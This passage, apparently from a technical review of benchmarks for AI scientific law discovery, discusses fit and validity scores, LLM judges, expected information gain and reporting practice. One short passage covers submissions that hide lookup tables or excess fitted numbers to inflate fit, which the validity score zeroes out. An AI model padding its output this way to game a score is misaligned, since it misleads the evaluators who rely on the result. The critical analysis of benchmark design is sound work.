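| GPT-4.1 | 0.461 | 0.304 | 0.174 |

GPT-4.1 found 29% of the true reactions and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 18%, yet Flash predicted the concentrations better. Duan and colleagues also report that the submitted mechanisms often fitted the experiments a model had run but failed when the starting concentrations were new.

### Checking a formula against the literature

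With real data, nobody knows the true equation, so a benchmark has to compare a submission with the best formula available. In SciLaws-Real, Huang and colleagues score fit and scientific validity separately. For tasks that measure an error, the fit score is

S_N = 1 − ½ · (m_sub / m_ref), limited to the range 0 to 1,

where m_sub is the submission's error and m_ref is the error of the best published formula. Equaling the published formula earns 0.5, halving its error earns 0.75, and a perfect prediction earns 1. An error at least twice that of the published formula earns 0. Some tasks use r², the share of variation that the formula explains, where higher is better. For these,

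S_N = 0.5 + ½ · (m_sub − m_ref) / (1 − m_ref), with the same limits.

If the published formula explains 90% of the variation and the submission 95%, the score is again 0.75.

The validity score is

S_V = a · M / N,

where N is the number of requirements for the task and M is the number that the formula meets. The requirements come from the scientific literature. For example, a quantity may have to stay positive, rise with a certain input or approach a known limit. GPT-5.4-mini, which also judges structure, runs the formula to check them. The factor a is 0 if the submission hides a lookup table or too many fitted numbers in its code, and 1 otherwise. The judge's agreement with experts on validity, a kappa of 0.82, was at the bottom of the range for pairs of experts, 0.82 to 0.91.

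The gold task shows what the validity score adds. Models must submit a formula for how readily gold absorbs neutrons of different energies. Absorption peaks sharply at a resonance. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of the fourteen models, with a fit score of 0.73. But the formula contained a second resonance, near 47 electronvolts, that is absent from the data. It met two of the five requirements and failed the check for hidden numbers, so its validity score was 0.

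To see how common such conflicts are, Huang and colleagues compared every pair of models whose fit scores differed on the same task. Across these 9,279 pairs, the better-fitting formula was also the more valid one 53.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The figure rose only to 66.4% for pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

Ties in validity explain part of this, because the calculation counts each one as half an agreement. They are probably common, since each task has only a few requirements. If half of the pairs were tied, the better-fitting formula would have been the more valid one in 57% of the rest, which is still a weak relationship.

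A validity score can't replace a fit score either. On the proton task, eight of the fourteen models scored 0 for fit, but seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. Their formulas had a plausible shape but gave the wrong numbers.

### Good models and good answers

Fit can predict which models are better at recovering hidden laws without predicting which laws a given model recovers. Across fourteen models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between average fit on SciLaws-Real and average structure score on SciLaws-Parallel, where the model has to recover a hidden equation. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest model, hardly changes the correlation. Within GPT-6's results, however, the correlation across the 118 problems was only 0.06.

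The two correlations are compatible because more capable models tend to do better at both fitting the data and recovering the hidden law. The high correlation makes average fit a reasonable guide to which model will recover more laws, but the low one means that a good fit on a given problem is almost no help in predicting whether GPT-6 will recover its law.

On the real carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with seasonal waves and beat the published formula, with a fit score of 0.78. In the simulated version, the hidden trend was exponential. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential during its analysis but submitted a quadratic, and it scored 0.25 for structure. On a problem about how crystals bend light, it recovered the full hidden law, but its fit score was only 0.21.

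The two scores come from different tests, which probably lowers the 0.06. Fit depends on how good the published formula is, and the hidden law differs from that formula. A cleaner comparison would measure prediction error and structure for the same submission.

### Explanations in words

At the end of each DiscoverPhysics run, the language model submits a short explanation of the physics and a Python function that predicts motion. To score the function, Wiemann and colleagues fit its free constants to the data the model collected. They then compute the mean squared distance between predicted and true positions for new particles, without noise, and divide it by the variance of the true paths.

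Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation out of 10, using a rubric that people wrote for each world, and the scorer converts the grade to a scale from 0 to 1. A run passes if the normalized error is below 0.1 and the explanation scores at least 0.9.

In one world, the force fades exponentially beyond a distance of about 2. The rubric can be summarized as follows:

| Points | Explanation |
|---|---|
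| 10 | Identifies the exponential fading, puts its length between about 1 and 4, and gives the role of each particle's property |
| 7–9 | Has the right idea but misses a detail, such as the length |
| 4–6 | Describes an ordinary attractive force without the fading, or mentions fading without giving its scale |
| 1–3 | Describes the wrong type of law |
| 0 | Is empty or irrelevant |

The pass mark of 9 falls inside the second band, so explanations that miss the same detail could pass or fail depending on how strict the judge is.

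GPT-5.5 had the lowest trajectory error (0.002, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7), while Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score (0.61, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.5). The difference in error is clear, but the difference in explanation scores is smaller than either score's standard error (0.03). On the 11 public worlds, GPT-5.5 met the error threshold in 64% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 45%. Over all 22 worlds, when passing also required the explanation, Opus 4.7 passed slightly more often. The sets of worlds differ, but the comparison suggests that the explanation requirement removed GPT-5.5's lead.

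Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then adjust its constants. In five of Opus 4.7's failed runs, the main problem was instead that the code did not match the explanation, which a judge that reads only the explanation can't detect. In one of these runs, the code assumed that the source of the force was always at the origin, so it gave wrong predictions when the source was elsewhere.

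The explanation score can also penalize a correct law. In one world, the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a generalization of the operator that describes ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square law that predicted almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 0.5 because it didn't mention the fractional operator. But on a plane, a fractional Laplacian of order one-half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159. The model estimated the constant as 0.16. If the world uses that order, the model found the right law and lost half its marks for describing it in simpler terms. Rubrics should therefore list equivalent descriptions.

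### Good explanations of wrong laws

SciGame provides the clearest evidence that an explanation score can't stand alone. Zhao and colleagues score predictions with

S = 1 / (1 + ē),

where ē is the average error in multiples of the permitted error. For the explanation, a judge model awards 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three criteria and averages them. The explanation should describe how the inputs affect the output, state a correct comparison or scaling rule, and stay within what the evidence supports. The judge sees the true law and the record of experiments, but not whether the predictions succeeded.

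The results below are for altered versions of recently published relations, where the models chose their own experiments and had no candidate formulas.

| Model | Explanation score | Predictions within tolerance (% of runs) | Exact law (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.988 | 98.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.862 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.815 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.805 | 22.2 | 8.3 |

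GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored almost as well as GPT-5.5's, although GPT-5.5's predictions were accurate about twelve times as often. Terra's average prediction score was 0.060. A single run with that score would have an average error about 16 times the permitted amount.

In the altered davemaoite relation, for example, the transition temperature rises faster and faster with pressure. Under the criteria, a model could earn marks for saying so even if its formula gave the wrong temperature at every pressure.

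Terra still scored 0.450 for its explanations of these altered relations when it received only the task description and ran no experiments, although none of its predictions were within tolerance. A benchmark builder should report this baseline beside the main score, since 0.815 looks less impressive in comparison.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, predicted accurately in nearly every run but rarely wrote the exact law. The same happened with the altered classical laws. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow a curve closely without having its true form. An exact-match score alone would have made Astra look only slightly better than GPT-5.5.

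### When the judge belongs to the same family

Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the explanations in DiscoverPhysics, including those by Claude Opus 4.7. A judge might give higher scores to explanations in the style of its own model family, and the gap between the two leading models was only 0.02.

Wiemann and colleagues offer a partial answer. When they limited the test to 2, 4 or 8 experimental rounds, the judge gave GPT-5.5 higher explanation scores than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 moved ahead only with 16 rounds. They argue that a judge biased toward Claude would be unlikely to produce this pattern. They also mention GPT-5.5's lower trajectory error, but a program calculates that, so it provides no evidence about the judge.

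The pattern rules out a large bias but not a small one. If the judge added 0.03 to the score of every Claude explanation, GPT-5.5 could still lead clearly at the lower limits, but the extra 0.03 would be enough to reverse the order at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that the concern remains and suggest averaging the scores of several judges.

SciGame has the same problem, because GPT-6 Astra judged every explanation, including its own, and received the highest score in the table above, 0.988. Its accurate predictions suggest that its explanations were good, but they can't show whether that score is too high. Builders can test for favoritism by having a model from another developer rescore the same explanations. If the gap between two models' scores changes with the judge, experts should grade a sample of explanations without knowing which model wrote each one.

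### Matching the scores to the claim

The right combination depends on what the benchmark's results are supposed to show.

| Claim | Scores to report together |
|---|---|
| The model found the hidden equation | Symbolic accuracy, with prediction error to check the constants |
| The model can predict the system | Prediction error inside and outside the range it queried |
| The model can predict new interventions | Forecast error on types of intervention it has not tried |
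| The model found which parts interact | Network or reaction recovery, with trajectory error to check the rates |
| The model improved on a published formula | Fit relative to that formula, and validity |
| The model understands the system | Explanation score and prediction error, with a baseline from runs without measurements |

When a claim needs two scores, the benchmark's builder should also count the runs that meet both standards. If 60% of runs pass on prediction and 60% pass on explanation, the share that pass on both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. DiscoverPhysics counts a run as a pass only if it meets both standards. Wiemann and colleagues call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary and also publish the separate scores, so readers can see whether a model failed on prediction or explanation.

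## Testing how well the model experiments

Prediction error, symbolic accuracy and explanation scores all measure the model's final submission. Even a correct law doesn't show that the experiments were good, because the model may have guessed well. To judge the experiments themselves, a benchmark has to measure how much each query could have taught the model.

### What makes a query informative

Suppose a model has one query left in the gravitation task and has narrowed the law down to two candidates, one with force proportional to 1/r^1.5 and the other with force proportional to 1/r². The model has scaled both laws to give the same force at r = 1, so a query there would be useless. At r = 1.1 the predictions differ by 5%, and at r = 10 they differ by a factor of 3.2.

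If the readings are exact, r = 1.1 and r = 10 are equally good choices, since any difference between the two predictions is enough to identify the law. But if each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%, a reading at r = 1.1 often falls between the predictions, and a model that picks the closer law is right only about 68% of the time. At r = 10, it is almost always right.

*Expected information gain* puts a number on this difference. It is the average reduction in uncertainty over all the results that an experiment might produce:

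EIG(d) = E[ H(θ) − H(θ | y, d) ]

Here d is the experiment, y is its result and θ is the unknown, in this case which of the two laws is true. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Two equally likely laws have an entropy of 1 bit.

| Distance queried | Ratio of the two predictions | Expected information gain (5% noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.15 bits |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 bit |
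| 10 | 3.16 | 1.00 bit |

The gain can't exceed 1 bit, because there is only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. A query at r = 2 is therefore nearly as good as one at r = 10. At r = 1.1, though, the model would have to average about 53 readings to separate the laws as well as one reading at r = 2 does.

The number also depends on which laws are on the list. A query gets no credit for possibly revealing a third law that nobody has thought of.

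### How BoxingGym scores experiments

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain to score language models in ten simulated systems, including animal growth, predators and prey, and moral judgments. In one system, a disease spreads at an unknown rate and the model chooses when to count the infected. At any plausible rate, almost nobody is infected very early and almost everybody is infected very late. The most informative time is in between, so a model can't do well simply by choosing extreme inputs.

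Most of these systems have no exact formula for the gain, so Gandhi and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) · Σₙ log [ p(yₙ | θₙ₀, d) / ( (1/M) · Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ, d) ) ]

The program draws a set of parameter values θₙ₀ and simulates a result yₙ from them. It then divides the probability of that result under those values by its average probability under M other draws. With the two gravitation laws at r = 10, a result from one law is practically impossible under the other, so the average probability is half the original one and the ratio is 2, a gain of 1 bit. At r = 1, the ratio is 1 and the gain is zero.

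The model is scored on regret, where lower is better. Regret is how far the expected gain from the model's chosen experiments falls short of the highest expected gain among 100 random experiments.

Gandhi and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, with up to ten experiments per run. GPT-4o had the lowest regret and predicted well in several systems. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some systems despite higher regret, so good predictions did not always come from good experiments. Telling a model what the system represented often did not help. In a task about locating signal sources, for example, a model assumed that the signal faded symmetrically around the origin and kept assuming this as more data came in. In a task about how people value delayed rewards, GPT-4o's errors grew as it ran more experiments.

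The benchmark also tests whether a model can pass on what it has learned. After ten experiments, the model writes an explanation for a "novice", which is always GPT-4o and can't run any experiments. The novices predicted less accurately than the models that had done the experiments, so those models did not pass on everything they had learned.

The regret score has a serious limitation for law discovery because it treats the form of the law as known and only the parameters of the true model as unknown. A language model that doesn't yet know how the signal fades with distance might sensibly take several readings along a line, but the score credits those readings only for what they reveal about parameters such as the sources' positions. A law-discovery benchmark should instead calculate the information gain over a list of rival laws, such as the original law and the altered versions in the same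 chain.

### Chosen experiments against random ones

A simpler test, which avoids the calculation, compares the same model's results on the same task when it chooses the experiments and when they are drawn at random. Any difference comes from the choice of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues built a random mode into DiscoverPhysics, in which the simulator draws the particles' starting conditions from a uniform grid and the model analyzes the trajectories and proposes laws as usual.

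Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Opus 4.7 improved each time the limit on rounds rose, from 2 to 4, 8 and then 16. GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanation score did not improve significantly beyond four rounds.

The open-weight models scored about the same in both modes, and Wiemann and colleagues suggest that these models don't make meaningful use of their experiments. That may be true, but low scores leave little room for a difference, because a model that can't work out the law from good data will score the same with bad data. Three of the six open models passed no world in five attempts, even with their own experiments.

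Having an open model analyze the trajectories that Opus 4.7 collected would separate these explanations. If the open model passed more worlds with that data, its own choice of experiments must have been limiting its score. If its score stayed the same, the problem would be in its analysis.

Choosing experiments well should matter more when the data are noisy, and one of Wiemann and colleagues' noise tests suggests that it does. In a world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7's explanation scores stayed high even with 50% noise. According to its logs, it identified the noise and designed experiments to reduce the effect. In a world with only two particles, explanation scores collapsed once the noise exceeded 20%.

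### Preset experiments against self-chosen ones

Zhao and colleagues compare the experiments a model chooses with a preset batch rather than with random experiments. A well-spread preset batch is harder to beat because it reflects someone's judgment about where to measure.

On altered versions of recently published relations, GPT-6 Astra got all its predictions within tolerance in 65.3% of runs when it was given eight preset measurements. When it chose up to eight measurements itself, it did so in only 30.6% of runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that preset measurements work better when few measurements are allowed.

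The comparison is unfair to the self-chosen condition. In the preset condition, every run ends with a submission based on eight measurements. In the self-chosen condition, a run counts as a success at eight measurements only if the model has submitted a good law by then. A run that succeeds after 20 measurements counts as a failure at eight, although the model might have predicted well from the first eight if it had been made to answer. The model also had no limit to plan for, so it had no reason to use fewer measurements. Most successful runs on these relations took between 9 and 64 measurements.

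Without a limit, the result reverses for the strongest models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which every prediction was within tolerance, again on altered versions of recent relations.

| Model | Four preset measurements | Own measurements, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.2 | 22.2 |
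| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 11.1 | 9.7 |

This comparison instead favors the strong models, which could take far more than four measurements. The models further down the table could also have taken more, so their losses are more surprising. They may have chosen poor measurements, or they may have stopped too early, since each model decides when it is confident enough to submit.

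Some of the losses probably come from trouble with the required procedure rather than from poor experimenting. In the self-chosen condition, a model has to list at least two hypotheses, predict the result of each experiment under every hypothesis, and submit only when its confidence passes a threshold. A run that breaks this stopping rule fails even if its predictions are accurate. On unaltered classical laws with the blended formula supplied, Qwen3.6 Plus succeeded in 41.7% of runs with no measurements, but in only 1.7% when it chose its own measurements. Extra data can't make a task that much harder, so the procedure is the most likely cause.

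A fair test would tell the model that it has exactly eight measurements, let it choose them one by one, and require an answer after the eighth. It would also run the same model on eight preset measurements and, separately, on eight random ones, with the same submission format throughout. Repeating this with 4, 16 and 32 measurements would show whether good choices matter most when data are scarce.

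Zhao and colleagues' results also show that some tasks need little experimenting. When GPT-6 Astra had the blended formula and only had to decide between two known laws, it succeeded in over 95% of runs on the recent relations after one query. That task resembles choosing between 1/r^1.5 and 1/r², where one well-placed query is enough.

### Using fewer measurements

Efficiency is another possible sign of good experimenting. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, split the work on NewtonBench's tasks between a language model and an ordinary program. Their method has three stages:

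1. The program changes one input at a time around a midpoint. It then estimates how strongly the output depends on each input and fits a product of powers to the readings.
2. The language model proposes up to five laws. The program adjusts their constants, compares their predictions at 2,048 possible inputs, and chooses up to four new measurements where the laws disagree most. This stage can last up to eight turns.
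3. A fresh prompt gives the model the measurements and any draft law, without the earlier conversation, and asks for a final law. The model can't take new measurements at this point.

Mandve and Fernando compared this with letting the model work freely. The figures below are for medium-difficulty laws, without noise and with a Python tool.

| | Measurements per run | Prediction error | Symbolic accuracy (%) |
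|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, working freely | 22.5 | 2.514 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the method | 8.6 | 0.202 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4.1, working freely | 43.0 | 0.626 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with the method | 8.9 | 0.149 | 43.1 |

The method reduces prediction error with fewer measurements, but better choice of experiments may not be the reason. Mandve and Fernando also ran a version in which the program chose the later measurements at random. With GPT-4.1-mini, the random version recovered 9 of 24 laws, while the two versions that looked for disagreement recovered 10 each. With GPT-4.1, the random version recovered 11 and the other two recovered 10 each. The disagreement versions had lower average prediction errors, but they also filtered the candidate laws differently.

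Part of the saving also comes from the rules. The method allows at most four measurements per turn after the opening ones, while the model working freely had no limit. The method also supplies the fitted powers, which nearly solve any task whose law is a product of powers. The gains in symbolic accuracy came from only a few areas of physics. For GPT-4.1, the method did better than free work in two of the twelve areas and matched it in the other ten.

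A low measurement count is not by itself evidence of skill, because a model can submit the textbook law after one query and be wrong. Success rates at several fixed measurement budgets are more informative because they show how much the model gains from additional measurements.

### Looking for a counterexample

The psychologist Peter Wason designed a much simpler test of how well people experiment in 1960. He showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted the rule. Many people guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tested it with triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was "any increasing sequence".

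*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) draws on a later analysis of this task by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha. A positive test uses an example that fits the current guess, and a negative test uses one that doesn't. If the guess is narrower than the real rule, as in Wason's task, only a negative test such as 1, 2, 3 can expose the error. If the guess is too broad, a positive test can expose it. For example, someone who guesses "any increasing sequence" when the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" can discover the mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which fits the guess but breaks the rule.

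Expected information gain covers both cases. Both rules predict a yes for 8, 10, 12, so testing that sequence provides 0 bits about which rule is right. Their predictions differ for 1, 2, 3, so testing that sequence provides 1 bit, whichever rule the person currently believes.

FalsifyBench replaces the numbers with categories of things. The model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". All three examples come from a narrower category, vertebrates, which can lead the model to guess too narrow a rule. The model has 20 turns to test other triples or guess the rule, and it may guess again after a wrong answer.

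Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 100 games with each of twelve models. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games, and only 27.3% of its tests were positive. The models without extended reasoning succeeded in at most 41% of games, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. In a statistical model of all 1,200 individual games, going from no positive tests to only positive ones cut the odds of success by a factor of about 60.

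That is strong evidence that negative tests help in these games, which the builders designed so that the first guess would be too narrow. A model that always tested outside its guess would do well here but could miss an error in a game where its guess was too broad, so a builder who wants to measure judgment should include both kinds of game.

Each model also acted as its own oracle, answering the player's tests in a separate conversation. Most of these oracles agreed with a human annotator 85% to 95% of the time. Their errors had no clear effect on success, but looking up the answers in the category database would have avoided them.

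In equation tasks, unlike Wason's, a numerical reading can contradict a law even when the model predicted that the two would agree. In the gravitation task, GPT-4.1 got a reading that contradicted the inverse-square law and submitted that law anyway.

### Evidence that models collect and don't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They collected more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight areas of science, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled the steps in the written records as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing, drawing a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to an answer. It also marked which steps depended on which.

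In 68% of the records, the model gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contradicting evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%.

The 68% is a share of records, so it doesn't mean that models ignored 68% of their evidence. It also combines different kinds of tasks: the rate was 82% in those that mainly require following a known procedure, where many results need no response, and 60% in those that require testing hypotheses. The 60% is the better figure to compare with law discovery.

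There is no obvious number to compare the 26% with, because a model whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so even a perfect scientist would score below 100%. The useful figure would be how often the models revised their hypothesis in runs where the evidence contradicted it. The three models are also well behind the current best, and one of them did the labeling.

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues tested more directly how models use evidence. They gave models the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its results, and let them continue. One or two steps were enough to improve performance on some procedural tasks, but models got better at identifying molecules and ions only when they received nearly the whole run. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in deciding what to do with the results.

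The software around the model made little difference. In a statistical model of success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of software for 1.5%. But the comparison included only two fairly standard designs, so it provides little evidence about a method like Mandve and Fernando's, which doesn't let the model choose the measurements.

### When a code tool lowers the score

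A tool can also change how a model investigates. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues found that a Python tool raised the average symbolic accuracy of weaker models on NewtonBench and lowered that of stronger ones.

| Model | Without code (%) | With code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 37.6 |
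| Qwen-3-235B | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 | 16.1 |

Code helps the weaker models because they struggle with arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it hurts stronger models because they use it to fit a formula that is good enough, then stop looking for others. They counted words in the models' reasoning that suggest exploring, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest settling, such as "confirm". Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of exploring words dropped sharply when it could use code once instead of not at all, while Qwen-3-235B's share stayed about the same.

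Zheng and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and it covers only two models because the others' reasoning wasn't accessible. A word count can also miss exploration done in code, since a model that fits five formulas in one Python script may never write "alternatively". Counting the different forms of law that each run fits, in code or in text, would be a better test.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote much less with the tool, about 19,000 tokens per task compared with 31,000 without it, so it may have done worse because it reasoned less. That can't explain every drop, because GPT-5-mini wrote slightly more with the tool and still lost almost seven points.

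### Better laws than the one submitted

A model that settles on a law too early may already have tried a better one. To check for this, Huang and colleagues used held-out data to score every formula that a model tried during a run on the fixed-data tasks of SciLaws-Real. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 0.14 higher for fit than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Several models found formulas of similar quality and differed mainly in which one they submitted.

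The gap somewhat exaggerates the models' mistakes. Huang and colleagues used data the model never saw to choose the best formula, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. A model that tries 50 formulas would show some gap even if it always made the most sensible choice from the data it had.

GPT-5.4-mini also had to choose among the final formulas from several independent runs. With 20 runs instead of 5, the best available fit score rose by 4.5 points and the best validity score by 5.3, but the scores of the formulas it chose rose by less than 2 points. When it chose from groups of five, 60% of the time another formula in the group scored higher on one of the two measures and at least as high on the other.

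A model given a fixed dataset can't collect more data to decide between two promising formulas. In an interactive benchmark it can, so it should query an input where their predictions differ. If it submits the worse formula with queries left over, it has experimented poorly as well as chosen poorly. Benchmark builders could count how often this happens by saving every formula the model fits.

### Is written reasoning good evidence?

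Much of this evidence depends on what models write about their own work. Ríos-García and colleagues labeled written steps, Zheng and colleagues counted words, and Bertolazzi and colleagues classified each test according to the guess the model had stated. All three groups assume that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its formula. The model may use a result without mentioning it, and a labeler would record that as ignored evidence. It may also describe a careful comparison of hypotheses when it would have submitted the same formula without one. Some companies also don't show their models' full reasoning.

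The queries, readings, code and submitted formula are firmer evidence than the model's written reasoning, because they record what the model did. If the model states two hypotheses whose predictions differ only at large distances and never measures there, its experiments were poor, however thorough its reasoning sounds.

Forecasts made in advance fall somewhere in between. SciGame's procedure already collects them, along with the model's confidence in each hypothesis. Suppose a model is equally confident in 1/r^1.5 and 1/r² and, given a force of 1 at r = 1, forecasts 0.0316 and 0.01 respectively at r = 10. If the reading is 0.0316 and the model's confidence stays at 50% each, it has failed to use the evidence, and a grader can see that without interpreting its prose. A benchmark builder can also use the forecasts and confidence levels to calculate each query's expected information gain under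 the model's own hypotheses.

However, asking for forecasts may change the behavior being measured. In Klahr and Dunbar's experiments with the programmable toy, people who first listed possible rules needed fewer programs to find the right one. A model that must state two hypotheses before every query may also experiment better than it would on its own, so a builder should run some episodes without this requirement.

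The most direct way to check whether a model relies on its measurements is to change them. After a run ends, the builder can replace the readings in its record with readings from a different law, remove the model's commentary, and ask for a new submission. A model that relies on the readings should submit a different formula. If GPT-4.1 still submitted the inverse-square law when the readings followed 1/r³, its answer would not have depended on them, whatever reasoning it wrote.

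## Running the evaluation and reporting the score

A benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the software it runs in, the tasks and the judge. Changing any of these last three can move the score by more than the gap between two models. GPT-5 averaged 72.9% on NewtonBench in the first version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues (October 2025) and 75.9% in the second (December 2025).

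### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of the run, reasoning effort, output limit |
| Tools | Code, curve fitting, and any analysis the software does for the model |
| Limits | Turns, queries and batch size, and whether the software enforces them |
| Noise | Size, and which readings it affects |
| Tasks | Which subset and version, and whether the tasks are public |
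| Runs | Number per task, and what the error bars measure |
| Judge | Model, prompt, and error rate on hand-labeled submissions |
| Invalid answers | How many, and how they enter the average |

Two tests of GPT-4.1 show why these details matter. Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 4.2% on NewtonBench's medium laws, as bare equations and without a code tool. Mandve and Fernando report 16.7% on what appears to be the same test, but they used only one of the three versions of each law, and GPT-4.1 was also the judge. Their figure comes from 4 successes in 24 runs, so luck may have contributed too. They also acknowledge that they can't fully identify from their records which hosted versions of the models they tested.

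Reasoning effort is easy to overlook. In DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues left each model on its default setting, which was "high" for Claude Opus 4.7 and "medium" for GPT-5.5. They describe both models' scores as lower bounds, but the difference in settings may also have affected the gap between them. In SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues set every reasoning model to "medium", which is fairer, although companies don't all mean the same thing by the word. They also allowed 65,536 tokens per reply because a lower limit cut off the models' code in the middle of an expression, and some of those failures would have looked like poor scientific reasoning.

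### Scoring a model together with its software

*Audited Epistemic Exploration*, the November 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, shows how much the harness, the software around the model, can contribute. Their harness, EpiCompass, records every hypothesis the model proposes. After each experiment, it compares the hypotheses with all the readings so far and marks each reading as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then reports its confidence in each hypothesis. Whenever the model proposes a law, EpiCompass samples four candidates and has the model choose one. Before the final answer, it shows the model the whole record and allows a revision.

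The table gives average symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench. The plain loop, called ReAct, simply alternates reasoning and actions.

| Model | Plain loop (%) | EpiCompass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 72.1 |

With the plain loop, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about 9 points below the older Flash-Lite, although it did much better on the other two benchmarks in the study. Something in the set-up may have held it back, and the first things to check would be its reasoning effort and its share of invalid answers.

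EpiCompass also does some of the scientist's work by listing inputs that the model has not varied and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has separated. In the enzyme tasks, temperature and acidity shift the readings by about 5%, so Yu and colleagues set the threshold for supporting evidence at 6%. A scientist studying an unknown system would not know the size of that shift. The 72.1% is therefore a score for Muse-Glimmer-30B and EpiCompass together.

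The gains on DiscoverPhysics come from far fewer runs than the gains on NewtonBench, which come from hundreds of runs per model. On DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate from 6.1% to 15.2%, or from 2 to 5 successes in 33 runs.

### Invalid answers

Some runs end without a usable formula, and researchers score these runs in different ways. Huang and colleagues give them zero. In SciLaws-Bench, the share of runs that produced a runnable formula ranged from 90.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 99.2% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. V4.1 Flash's average structure score was 46.6%, behind V4 Pro's 49.8%. If the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, leaving them out would raise V4.1 Flash's score to 51.6% and V4 Pro's to 50.2%, reversing their order.

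For DiscoverPhysics, Yu and colleagues assign a large constant error to code that doesn't run, then take the geometric mean of the errors over all runs. This mean depends on the constant they choose. If the code fails in 5 of 33 runs, a constant a thousand times larger nearly triples the mean.

A submission can also be invalid at only some inputs. Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it enters a new material, gives an angle through an inverse sine, which is undefined when its argument exceeds 1. NewtonBench's error score skips test inputs where the submission returns no number. Mandve and Fernando found a submission that received an ordinary-looking error of 0.957 even though it returned numbers at only 770 of the 4,259 inputs where the true law has a value.

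Mandve and Fernando found that 15 of their 576 submissions had no finite error score, and another 14 had a finite score even though some predictions were missing. They therefore added a stricter measure, which counts a run as a success only if it gives a number wherever the true law does and its error is below a threshold, and which keeps failed runs in the total. With a threshold of 0.1 on medium laws with a code tool, GPT-4.1 still did better with their method, succeeding in 66.7% of runs compared with 54.2% without it.

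The score also ignores plus and minus signs. Two submissions predicted the wrong sign at some inputs and still had errors below 0.1.

### One success in five attempts

Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wiemann and colleagues ran each model five times in each of DiscoverPhysics's 22 worlds. If c of the five attempts at a world succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a success is

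1 − C(5 − c, k) / C(5, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a world with one success, this gives 0.2 for one attempt, 0.4 for two and 1 for five. Pass@k is the average over all worlds. In these terms, Claude Opus 4.7's scores given earlier are 26.4% at pass@1 and 50.0% at pass@5.

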